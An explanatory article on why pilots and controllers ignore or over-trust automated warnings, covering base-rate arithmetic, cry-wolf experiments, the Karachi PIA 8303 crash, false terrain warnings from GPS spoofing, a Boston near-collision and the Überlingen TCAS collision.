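# When operators ignore or over-trust automated warnings in aviation and network operations

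## How warning systems work and when to trust them

A warning system monitors a process for danger and alerts a person when it detects any. Airliners carry systems that warn pilots of rising ground, engine fires and other aircraft. Air traffic controllers, who work on the ground to keep aircraft apart, use radar displays that show a *conflict alert* when two aircraft are too close or soon will be. Telephone and power companies run *network operations centres*, where staff watch the network and respond to its alarms. In most of these settings, the equipment only gives the warning, and a person decides what to do. Winder and Kuchar (2000), two engineers at MIT, describe an alerting system as automation that makes bad outcomes from rare failures less likely in a system that people control.

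Operators sometimes disregard a warning that turns out to be true, and sometimes wrongly take the absence of a warning as proof that all is well. In *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, Mumaw reviewed 46 airline accidents from 1998 to 2014 for NASA. In the vast majority, the crew either received no alert for the hazard or received one that did not help them enough. How far to trust a warning, or the absence of one, depends on a few quantities related by simple arithmetic.

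### From measurement to warning

Most warning systems work in three steps. Sensors measure something, such as the position of an aircraft or the temperature of an engine bay. Software uses the measurements to estimate the danger, often by predicting what will happen next. The software then sounds a warning if the estimate crosses a threshold.

Conflict alerts, unlike fire detectors, depend almost entirely on prediction. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes the basic calculation, which uses the position, heading and speed of two aircraft to work out the time until they meet. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025) explains that the conflict alerts on American controllers' displays do this by dead reckoning, which means the software projects each aircraft's current motion forward. If two aircraft 30 nautical miles apart approach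 head-on at 450 knots each, the gap closes by 15 miles a minute and will be down to three miles in 1 minute 48 seconds. If the rule is to warn whenever the predicted gap falls below three miles within two minutes, the alert sounds immediately.

The same rule can work as designed and still produce a useless warning. In an example from Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways head toward each other for a while before each turns onto its own final path. Dead reckoning leaves out the turn, so the alert sounds. This is a *nuisance alert*, a warning that is correct by the system's rules but calls for no action from the operator. A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that does not exist, for instance when a faulty altitude report puts an aircraft at the wrong height. Both take up the controller's time and lower the share of warnings that deserve a response.

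Warning systems that look further ahead give operators more time to respond, but their predictions are less accurate. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes this trade-off in traffic displays for pilots. A longer look-ahead makes the future paths of aircraft less certain, which leads to more false alarms for a given number of misses. American en route centres, which handle traffic between airports, have a second tool, the Conflict Probe, that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. It uses planned routes as well as radar, and delays each alert until the prediction reaches a set level of certainty. The delay makes alerts more accurate but leaves controllers less time to respond.

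Setting the threshold involves a similar trade-off. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such problems, sorts every situation into one of four outcomes. If the danger is real, a warning is a *hit* and silence is a *miss*. If there is no danger, a warning is a *false alarm* and silence is a *correct rejection*. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but also some correct rejections into false alarms, because the software can't perfectly distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones. Wickens and Colcombe built this trade-off into two experiments. Student pilots steered a cursor while monitoring a traffic display, and the experimenters fixed in advance how an imperfect alert would classify 80 passing aircraft, 46 of them on conflicting paths.

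| Outcome | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (conflict, warning) | 36 | 42 |
| Misses (conflict, silence) | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms (no conflict, warning) | 10 | 16 |
| Correct rejections (no conflict, silence) | 24 | 18 |

The lower threshold caught six more conflicts and added six more false alarms, but the ratio is rarely one to one. *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) plots the tradeoff as a curve of unnecessary alerts against collisions, and a designer picks a point on it. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both takes better sensors or better prediction. Wickens and Colcombe write that designers generally choose a low threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

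### What share of warnings is true

Designers test a warning system by measuring how many dangers it catches and how many harmless situations set it off, but an operator who has just heard an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true. That likelihood depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how often the danger occurs in the situations the system monitors.

If a danger occurs in 1 situation out of 10,000, a system that detects 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in only 1% of harmless situations will be right in just under 1% of its warnings. In a million situations there are 100 dangers, and the system catches 99 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 1% of the 999,900 harmless situations, which is 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,098 warnings in total, 99 are true.

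In general, if b is the base rate, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability p that a given warning is true is

p = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

When the danger is rare, the share of warnings that are true (p) depends far more on the false-alarm rate (f) than on the detection rate. Raising detection from 99% to 100% moves p only from 0.98% to 0.99%. To make even half the warnings true, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

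Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, uses a milder case to explain why developers and operators disagree about the same machine. An imaginary cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It catches 90% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other items, which looks good in a test report. But 500 of its 590 alarms are false, so the people who open the flagged boxes find a threat only 15% of the time. Cazares proposes adding a second, more expensive scanner that examines only the 590 flagged items. The base rate of threats among those items is already 15%, and 81% of the second scanner's alarms are true, though two more threats are missed. An operator who investigates an alarm before acting on it serves much the same purpose as the second scanner.

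Because p depends on the base rate, it is never a property of the equipment alone. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments using an alarm with a fixed detection rate of 80% and a fixed false-alarm rate of 40%. By changing only how often faults occurred, they produced alarms that were true 10% of the time for some participants and 90% of the time for others. The same warning system can therefore give mostly true alarms in one airspace or network and mostly false ones in another.

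Real conflict alerts do better than the 1% in the worked example, but Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite an estimate that 62% of the alerts in American en route airspace needed no action from the controller.

### When a warning deserves a response

It is tempting to conclude that a warning which is wrong 99 times out of 100 deserves to be ignored. That does not follow, because the two possible mistakes have different prices. Suppose that responding costs c, and that when the warning is true, responding averts a loss L. Someone who responds pays c for certain. Someone who ignores the warning pays nothing most of the time and L with probability p, an expected cost of p × L. So the operator should respond when

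p × L > c

A warning that is true 1% of the time is worth obeying if the loss it could prevent is more than 100 times the cost of responding, as it often is in aviation. As a hypothetical example, if abandoning a landing and going around cost $5,000 in fuel and delay, and a runway collision cost $500 million, obeying a warning would break even at a 1 in 100,000 chance of it being true.

The value of c should include any danger the response itself creates, as when a climb away from one aircraft leads towards another. L should be smaller when a late response may avert only part of the loss. The rule also treats each warning in isolation. Meteorologists have long used the same calculation to value weather forecasts, and Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modified it because people who receive many false warnings stop complying. For a designer, then, a false alarm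 does more harm than wasting one response, since it can also reduce the response to a later, true warning. This loss of response, whether people answer more slowly or not at all, is the *cry-wolf effect*.

Heavy workload raises c. A controller with two aircraft on frequency can look into an alert with almost no disruption to other work. With fifteen, the same few seconds take attention away from the other thirteen, and the controller then needs more time to resume the earlier task. Suppose L is 300 times c on a quiet shift. A warning that is true 1% of the time then carries an expected loss of 3c and deserves a response. If a heavier workload quadruples c while L stays the same, the expected loss is less than the new c, and the same warning no longer deserves a response. Heavy workload doesn't justify discounting alerts generally, because crowded airspace probably also has a higher base rate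 of conflicts, which raises p.

Operators often have a third choice, which is to check the warning first. If a check costs k and shows whether the warning is true, checking first and responding only to true warnings costs k + p × c on average. When p is 1%, that beats responding blindly as long as the check costs less than 99% of what the response costs. It beats ignoring the warning if k + p × c is less than p × L. But checking is dangerous when it uses up the seconds needed to escape.

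In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students ran a simulated chemical plant in which a red light flagged faulty containers, while also doing mental arithmetic. In the first experiment, they could not check whether an alarm was true. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Another 16 responded to some alarms and ignored others, which is a poor strategy. If 30% of alarms are true, responding to a random 30% of them is right 58% of the time, while ignoring them all is right 70% of the time.

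Ignoring the alarms was the sensible choice in that experiment whenever fewer than half were true, because participants gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they ignored a true alarm or responded to a false one. The result is good evidence that people adjust to the share of alarms that are true, but weaker evidence about what they would do in a cockpit, where one miss can kill everyone on board.

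In the second experiment, participants could check the raw data, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even the group whose alarms were true only 10% of the time checked nearly every one, although the scoring did not reward that much caution. Almost doubling the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, made little difference. But when participants had to do a third task at the same time, the 10% group ignored most of its alarms, and three of its twelve members ignored more than 90%.

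### Compliance and reliance on silence

A warning system gives the operator information both when it sounds and when it does not. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes *compliance*, which means acting when the system warns, from *reliance on silence*, which means taking no precaution because the system has not warned. Researchers usually call the second "reliance", which is confusing because the word also covers dependence on automation in general.

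A warning system's silence is usually excellent evidence that there is no danger. In the example of the danger that occurs once in 10,000 situations, the system is silent 989,902 times in a million and misses a danger in one of those cases. The same decision rule applies, with p replaced by the chance that danger is present when the system is silent. If the loss is 100,000 times the cost of a precaution, the expected loss when the system is silent is about a tenth of that cost, so the operator is right to skip the precaution and get on with other work.

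All of this assumes that the system is running. If it has failed, silence carries no information, and the chance of danger goes back to the base rate of 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then ten times the cost of the precaution, so taking no precaution is a serious mistake. A failed system can look identical on the screen to a working one that has detected no danger. An operator who relies on silence therefore needs a separate sign that the system is still working.

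Meyer's distinction suggests that false alarms reduce only compliance, while misses reduce only reliance on silence. The part about misses has held up fairly well. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a drifting cursor while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Each student had either no alarm, a perfect alarm, one that gave 32 false alarms and no misses in 80 trials, or one with 32 misses and no false alarms. When a true alarm sounded, students with the miss-prone system responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect one. Students whose system gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds.

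False alarms, however, hurt performance both when the alarm sounded and when it was silent. During silence, the false-alarm group steered worse than the perfect-alarm group, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. They didn't need to, since their system never missed a failure and they knew it erred toward false alarms. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so conspicuous and annoying that they lower people's opinion of the whole system. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report a related effect from other laboratories, where operators who found one of eight signals unreliable soon lost trust in the other seven, which were perfect.

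Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, found that pilots complied less with the alert but steered better when the threshold was lower. The difference in design probably explains much of the disagreement. Dixon and colleagues added false alarms to a system that had no misses, whereas Wickens and Colcombe added false alarms and removed misses together, as lowering a real threshold does. Both studies are small, with at most eight people in each of Dixon's groups, so the direction of the effects deserves more weight than their size.

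Workload also affects how much operators rely on the absence of an alarm. When participants in the study by Manzey and colleagues could check the data behind a green light, they checked none of the green lights when these were 98% accurate and about 40% when they were 93% accurate. With the third task added, they checked only about 9% of the green lights at 93% accuracy because they were too busy to check more.

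Laboratory studies probably understate this problem. A participant who sees dozens of misses in an hour quickly learns that the system can fail to warn of a real problem. A controller or network engineer might go years without seeing a miss but get false alarms every shift. Operators therefore learn to doubt warnings and to assume all is well when there are none, even where the stakes would justify taking warnings more seriously and being somewhat cautious in their absence.

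### Too much reliance and too little

Research on warnings is part of a wider literature on how people use automation, and it takes much of its vocabulary from *Humans and automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). They define *misuse* as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that could have helped. They write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and misses did not consider the base rate. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people left in it. An operator who ignores an alarm may therefore be coping with a threshold that someone else chose.

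Cazares recounts a case of disuse at Los Angeles International Airport in 2006. A radar system gave a false alarm, and the controllers turned off its sound. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

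Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to use it. They call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do, *overtrust* when it exceeds the automation's capability, and *distrust* when it falls short. They use *resolution* to describe how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A controller may know correctly that half of all conflict alerts need no action, but if nearly all the alerts that need no action come from one pair of curved approaches, that average is a poor guide to alerts both there and elsewhere.

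Operators deciding whether to act on a warning need more than trust that matches the system's capability, because the decision rule also contains c and L. An operator who correctly believes that a certain alarm is true 1% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust, but ignoring the alarm may still be a fatal mistake. *Calibrated reliance* therefore has to match both the system's reliability in the situation at hand and the consequences of an error. *Over-reliance* is trusting a system more than its reliability and the stakes justify, and *under-reliance* is trusting it less. The same person can do both with the same system by ignoring its alarms and always assuming that nothing is wrong when it is silent.

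### Fixed rules and learned models

Fixed rules produced most of the warnings in the best-documented accidents, from the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, to the 2025 collision over the Potomac River in Washington. For each rule, engineers wrote the calculation and the threshold in advance. In a learned model, an algorithm fits the calculation to examples instead of engineers writing it.

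The older cases still bear on AI because, with either kind of system, the operator must choose whether to act, check or carry on, and doesn't know whether the machine is right. Hobbs and Li (2023) reason this way in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, where one of their main examples is a system on F-16 fighters that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. It contains no machine learning, and they count 13 pilots whose lives it has saved. Its designers let it act only later than a pilot would, to avoid nuisance activations. They had reason to be careful, since one pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

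It is harder to estimate p for a learned model, including the kind that now sorts alarms in operations centres. An engineer who knows that a conflict alert uses dead reckoning can predict that curved approaches will set it off, and can warn controllers. Hobbs and Li describe neural networks as in effect a black box to their users, and warn that AI can be brittle and fail in unfamiliar ways. A count of past errors still gives an average for such a model, but it is much less help in identifying the situations where that average does not apply.

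## Pilots and cockpit warnings, true and false

Pakistan International Airlines flight 8303 crashed on 22 May 2020. In about the last 100 seconds before the Airbus A320 touched the runway at Karachi, its two pilots got red warnings about their speed, autopilot and landing gear, as well as 16 spoken alerts about the ground. All of them were correct by the system's rules, but the pilots continued the approach and landed with the wheels up.

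### The approach to Karachi

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan, in *Accident of Pakistan International Airlines Flight PIA 8303* (2023), reconstructed the flight from its data and voice recorders. The approach went wrong well before the first warning. The flight computer still contained a holding pattern, a loop flown while waiting to land, so it planned the descent for a route 23 nautical miles longer than the one the pilots flew. Fifteen miles from the runway, the aircraft was at about 9,000 feet instead of 3,000.

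The controller offered the pilots an orbit, a full turn that would have given them room to lose height, but they declined. The controller then told them twice to turn left, and they answered that they were lined up with the runway. They had already lowered the landing gear, more than ten miles out. As the autopilot descended toward the correct path, the nose dropped more than 13 degrees below the horizon, and at that angle the autopilot disconnects.

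| Seconds before runway contact | Approximate height | Warning | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2,700 ft | Autopilot off; overspeed | Neither pilot acknowledged either warning aloud |
| 95 to 92 | 2,000 ft | "Sink rate", then "pull up" twice | First officer raised the nose and slowed the descent |
| 91 | 1,700 ft | Overspeed continues | One pilot raised the landing gear without saying so |
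| 63 | 1,200 ft | Overspeed resumes after a short pause | Extended the flaps further, still too fast for them |
| 40 | 750 ft | Landing gear not down | Captain said "Cancel it"; one pilot silenced the chime |
| 34 | 500 ft | Chime sounds again, for the gear | One pilot silenced it again four seconds later |
| 33 to 12 | 440 ft to 24 ft | "Too low terrain" ten times, "pull up" twice, "sink rate" once | Continued the approach |

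Both engines scraped along the concrete, starting about 4,500 feet past the beginning of the runway. The crew then took off again. The scraping had broken open gearboxes under the engines, so the oil drained out and both engines failed. The aircraft crashed among houses 1,340 metres short of the runway, less than six minutes after first touching it. Of the 99 people on board, 97 died, and one person on the ground died later in hospital.

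The tower controller had seen sparks and told the approach controller by telephone that the wheels weren't down, but neither told the crew. The investigators count this omission among the primary causes.

Heeding the gear warning may have been the easiest way to avoid the accident. The wheels took about 13 seconds to extend, and a pilot silenced the second chime 30 seconds before contact, so there was still time to lower them. Airbus later simulated the same fast, late touchdown with the gear down and found that the aircraft could have stopped on the runway using maximum braking and reverse thrust, though a tyre might have burst.

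### Why the warnings failed to stop the landing

The spoken alerts came from the *ground proximity warning system*, which uses a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly below. One of its rules compares that height with the rate of descent. Just before the first "pull up", the aircraft was about 2,200 feet up and descending at 7,400 feet a minute, fast enough to reach the ground in 18 seconds. Under Airbus's procedure, pilots who hear "pull up" must begin an escape climb immediately and from memory. The first officer, who was flying, pulled back far enough to slow the descent to about 2,000 feet a minute. This stopped the alerts after four seconds, but the aircraft was still too high and too fast to land properly.

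Another rule produces an alert when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Below 500 feet and 190 knots, the voice says "too low gear". At higher speeds it says "too low terrain". Flight 8303 stayed above 190 knots throughout the approach, so the crew heard ten alerts about terrain and did not hear "too low gear" until after they had hit the runway and taken off again. The afternoon was clear, with seven kilometres of visibility. Pilots looking at a runway ahead could easily have taken a terrain alert for a mistake, although nothing on the recordings confirms that these pilots did.

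The gear warning did not have a distinctive sound either, because on the A320 it shares a repeating chime with the overspeed warning. The chime had already been sounding for most of the previous minute because the crew had extended the flaps at too high a speed, so the only new signs were a line of red text and a red arrow beside the gear lever. Three seconds after the gear warning began, the captain said "Cancel it" in Urdu. A pilot pressed the emergency cancel button, which stopped the overspeed chime. The same chime then started for the gear, and a pilot cancelled that too, but the text and arrow stayed lit. The usual button for silencing alarms does not work on either warning, and Airbus reserves the emergency button for spurious cautions, a less serious class of alert.

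The recordings show which alarms sounded, what the pilots said and when the controls moved, but not what the captain meant by "it" or whether he knew the wheels were up. The investigators think the first officer most probably raised the gear, and point out that he asked 36 seconds later whether they should fly the orbit after all. The captain refused and took over the controls. If the first officer did raise the gear without saying so, the captain may have believed it was still down and taken a true warning for a false one. He then tried to brake and stay on the runway as in a normal landing, which fits that belief but would also fit his being too absorbed in landing to take in any warning.

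The Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan blames the crew's departures from procedure and disregard of the controller, and describes the pilots as overconfident, complacent and poor at working together. The poor teamwork is well documented, since the pilots skipped the approach briefing and rarely told each other what they were doing. The overconfidence is an inference, partly from remarks such as the captain's "He will be surprised what we have done", which the investigators think was probably about the controller. They also conclude that fasting for Ramadan probably impaired both pilots' judgement, but could not determine whether it affected their flying.

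The captain's earlier flights are better evidence. The airline had analysed data from only six of the 289 flights he made in the previous 12 months. When analysts examined the rest after the crash, they found numerous approaches that were too high or too fast, some of which had triggered ground proximity warnings. He had continued several of these unstable approaches and had never gone around. He would have learned from each safe landing after a warning that such warnings could be ignored. The cry-wolf effect normally starts with false alarms, but true warnings can apparently have a similar effect if a pilot ignores them and still lands safely.

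### How a false position triggers "pull up"

A radio altimeter looks straight down, so it gives little notice of a mountain ahead. Most airliners therefore also have a look-ahead function that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. The position normally comes from satellite navigation, usually GPS. Interference takes two forms. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals, and *spoofing* replaces them with false ones. Spoofing can produce a terrain warning as follows:

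1. A transmitter sends out imitations of satellite signals. The real signals are very faint by the time they reach an aircraft, so stronger imitations can take their place.
2. The aircraft's receiver calculates a false position, altitude and time from the imitations.
3. The terrain system looks up the ground ahead of the false position and compares its height with the altitude it has for the aircraft.
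4. If the ground on the map is too close to that altitude, the voice calls "pull up".

Thierry Oriol, a Boeing 777 pilot and member of a French pilots' union, described this sequence in AFP's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*. Some crews in cruise had heard alarms to pull the stick fully back and apply full power. For this to happen, the system must have the altitude wrong as well as the map position, because airliners often cruise at 35,000 feet and Mount Everest is only about 29,000 feet high.

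False terrain warnings can continue after GPS interference ends. A 2024 industry workgroup on spoofing, whose findings are on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, named the degraded terrain warning system as its greatest safety concern. The workgroup found that the system does not work properly after spoofing even when GPS reception returns, and called the number of false alerts "astounding". A crew may therefore fly through interference over one country and hear a false warning while descending into another.

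The same fault can also cause missed warnings. If the false position is over flat ground while the aircraft is approaching a mountain, the look-ahead function will not warn the crew. The basic rules that use the radio altimeter still work, but they may give only seconds of warning. Once spoofing has corrupted the position, the absence of a look-ahead warning is not evidence that the way ahead is clear.

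### How many flights are affected

Benoit Figuet, a researcher in Zurich, estimated that GPS interference of all kinds affects around 900 flights a day, in a 2026 report carried by the American television station KEYT. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, put the number of spoofing incidents in 2025 at about 6,000, according to an Aviation Week article excerpted in RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The article also reports a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be 300,000 a year, or about 820 a day. That is close to Figuet's estimate, which is mildly reassuring, although the two figures measure different things.

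Most of the recent growth in GPS interference seems to have come in 2024. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) reports an average of 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites industry data showing more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents that year. The airlines' trade association IATA (2026) found only a slight rise in GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, but warned that late reports could still add to the total.

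Interference varies widely between routes, which daily averages don't show. In the same Aviation Week article, long-haul operators report interference on almost every flight from Europe to the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. RTÉ mentions more than 700 flights with suspected spoofing in Gulf air corridors by March 2026. A pilot who regularly flies these routes will encounter interference far more often than the worldwide average.

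None of these figures is a count of false "pull up" warnings, which occur on only some of the affected flights. The share of terrain warnings that are true is therefore unknown. Real encounters with terrain are so rare for airliners that even a modest number of false warnings could make up most of the total.

### What crews are told, and what they do

Official advice mostly covers the hours before and after a warning. According to RTÉ, crews should cross-check their position against other navigation sources and use several satellite systems if they have the equipment. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants pilots to report every suspected case. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, asks them to include which equipment was affected, how they responded and any maintenance after the flight. IATA encourages each airline to assess the risk on its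 own routes. This advice helps crews expect false warnings, but a pilot who has just heard "pull up" has no time to compare navigation sources.

For those seconds, Airbus's instruction to the A320 crew in Karachi was to climb immediately. Pilots on many airliners can also switch off the look-ahead function and leave the radio-altimeter rules working. This prevents false warnings in cruise, where there is no terrain to hit. But it also adds a risk of an accident, because a crew that forgets to switch the function back on may take the lack of a warning during the descent to mean that the path is clear.

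The evidence that crews have begun to discount the warning is mostly worried testimony. Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, said in the KEYT story that interference was "becoming normalized" and that pilots might lose trust in critical safety systems. RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* (2025) raises the same fear after a false terrain warning that grounded an airliner for a week. Neither gives a case of a crew ignoring a true warning because of earlier false ones. In September 2024, aviation-safety officials told The Wall Street Journal (2024) that spoofing had disrupted some flights but had not posed major safety risks.

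The fear is still reasonable. Pilots have far more training and far more to lose than the students who ignored alarms that were mostly false in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues. But a lack of known accidents is weak evidence that pilots don't respond the same way. A pilot may go a whole career without hearing a true "pull up", so any change in how pilots respond could stay hidden for years.

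### A false warning on a Boston runway

A false warning can also be dangerous when the crew responds to it sensibly. On 20 June 2026, an American Airlines Boeing 737 was waiting to take off from Boston's Logan Airport on a runway that crosses another. A small plane had just landed on the other runway, and a Delta Air Lines Airbus A319 was approaching that runway. The following sequence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2026), an independent website.

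The controller cleared the American crew for takeoff, and 23 seconds later the aircraft began to move. A warning then indicated an incorrect takeoff setting, so the pilots cut the power and stopped. The captain checked the flaps, trim, parking brake and speedbrake, which were all set correctly, and the crew concluded that the warning was "likely erroneous". They began to roll again 31 seconds after their first attempt.

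The controller thought he had seen the aircraft start its takeoff. He heard nothing more from the crew and turned to getting the small plane out of Delta's way. When the American jet finally began its takeoff, Delta was about to land. Delta's captain saw the jet and called off the landing. The two aircraft, with 318 people on board, came within about 670 feet of each other. The controller asked the American crew where they were going, and they replied that he had cleared them to take off. He told investigators he had come to believe he must not have, because he hadn't tilted the paper strip for that flight, which he normally did after giving a clearance.

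CNN's *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* describes the warning as false without qualification. The investigators have so far recorded only the crew's opinion that it was false. They are still analysing the flight data and have not yet determined a probable cause. The delay clearly mattered, but the crew could also have told the controller that they had stopped, and the controller could have checked that they had gone.

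Stopping was still the right response. Taking off with the flaps set wrongly can kill everyone on board, and checking them took less than half a minute. The delay seemed negligible from the cockpit, but the clearance had depended on the aircraft leaving promptly. Responding to a warning can therefore disrupt other people's plans in ways the crew may not be able to see. A short radio call would have prevented much of the disruption.

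### Whether pilots should always obey

Pilots have strong reasons to obey every "pull up" warning. If the crew of flight 8303 had followed any of the four they heard, they would have climbed away from the runway with working engines. A fixed rule also saves time and gives a captain who is determined to land less discretion to continue.

Pilots can have good reason to obey a warning even when most warnings are false, because near an airport obeying usually means a climb and another approach. On the earlier hypothetical figures for a go-around, obeying is the better choice if more than one warning in 100,000 is true, so the pilot should climb even if spoofing produced thousands of false warnings for every true one.

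"Always obey" is the wrong rule for a terrain warning in level cruise at 35,000 feet. The standard altimeter works by air pressure, which spoofing cannot change, and a normal reading at that height means the aircraft is above every mountain on Earth. The warning is almost certainly false, while a sudden full-power climb could injure passengers who are not strapped in, stall the aircraft in thin air, or take it towards traffic that may be only 1,000 feet above.

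At cruising height, the pilot can check the warning against the altimeter without knowing the aircraft's position. Lower down, the pilot needs the position to judge the warning, because an aircraft at 12,000 feet is safe over the sea but could hit a mountain in parts of the Caucasus. Spoofing corrupts the position data, and though ground radio beacons or a controller's radar can supply the position instead, using them takes time the crew may not have. Unless the crew has already established its position from such a source, it should climb before checking the warning.

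A better rule than "always obey" would therefore be for pilots to obey every "pull up" below a set height, chosen for each region to be above the highest ground for a wide distance around. Above that height, they could check the pressure altimeter and carry on. The airline should choose the height before the flight, because a crew that decides case by case can drift into the habits of the captain of flight 8303. After any spoofing, the crew should also treat the look-ahead function as failed until they confirm that it works.

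About a quarter of the spoofing incidents in EASA's 2025 figure happened during approach, when the aircraft is low, the crew is busy and a true warning leaves the least time to react. Under the rule, pilots must dismiss a spoken warning in cruise, then obey the same warning without hesitation an hour later. How reliably they can do that after dozens of false warnings is unknown, but airlines could find out by testing crews in simulators.

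## The Überlingen collision, where a controller and a warning system disagreed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had given timely instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. But a controller in Zurich had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did. Unlike the pilots at Karachi, who had disregarded both their warnings and the controller, the Tupolev's pilots had received conflicting instructions and could follow only one.

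### How TCAS works

TCAS, short for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, needs no controller and no equipment on the ground. It relies on transponders, devices that answer radio queries automatically. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, describes the process:

1. TCAS sends out a query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing.
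2. Every second, the computer recalculates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest, and how far apart in height they will be.
3. If the height gap will be too small, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest point when flying above 20,000 feet. This *traffic advisory* prompts them to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre.
4. At about 35 seconds, the crew hears a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew's instruction is to climb and the other's is to descend.

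TCAS is designed for a pilot who reacts within five seconds and climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. If that is not enough, it issues a stronger advisory for 2,500 feet a minute. Below about 1,000 feet TCAS gives no resolution advisories, which is why the airliner in the 2025 Potomac collision received only a traffic advisory.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over Lake Constance, but the Boeing's reported altitude was 25 to 50 feet lower. TCAS avoids making flight paths cross where it can, so it directed the lower aircraft to descend. A controller's display, which gives heights in hundreds of feet, can't reliably show such a small difference. The Zurich display also didn't show when a crew had received an advisory, so the controller would learn of it only if a pilot reported it by radio.

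### The last fifty seconds

The aircraft were approaching at right angles and closing by a nautical mile every five seconds. The Tupolev's crew had been following the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and had seen its lights. An instructor in the right-hand seat was in command and was supervising the captain, who was flying the aircraft. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them.

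| Seconds before collision | Tupolev and controller | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic"; copilot is away from his seat |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet; instructor orders the descent | Level at 36,000 feet |
| 36 | Captain begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; captain begins to descend within two seconds |
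| 33 | Copilot says TCAS is calling for a climb; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | Descent continues |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction; instructor acknowledges it | Copilot sees the Tupolev two seconds later |
| 22 | Descending at about 1,900 feet a minute | TCAS: "increase descent"; captain complies |
| 19 | Controller says the other aircraft is to the right; it is to the left | Copilot is back in his seat |
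| 13 | Controller has turned to another aircraft | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot points this out | Descending at about 2,400 feet a minute |
| 2 to 1 | Captain pulls up sharply | Captain pushes the controls fully forward |

Either plan alone would have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so it would have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first two TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. Even ignoring both instructions would have been safer for the Tupolev than descending. If it had stayed at 36,000 feet and the Boeing had descended at the rate TCAS first called for, the Boeing would have passed roughly 700 feet below it.

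Whether a manoeuvre helps therefore depends on what the other crew is doing, which the simple rule for responding to warnings (p × L > c) leaves out. The Boeing's crew was already carrying out its part of the TCAS plan. The BFU suggests that the instructor may not have known that the other aircraft normally receives the opposite advisory, or may have trusted controllers more than TCAS. It could not determine which explanation was right.

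His training and manuals would have helped him little. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, the airline had no simulator equipped with it, and neither pilot had ever received a real resolution advisory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS advisory, but also ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and called TCAS an additional instrument.

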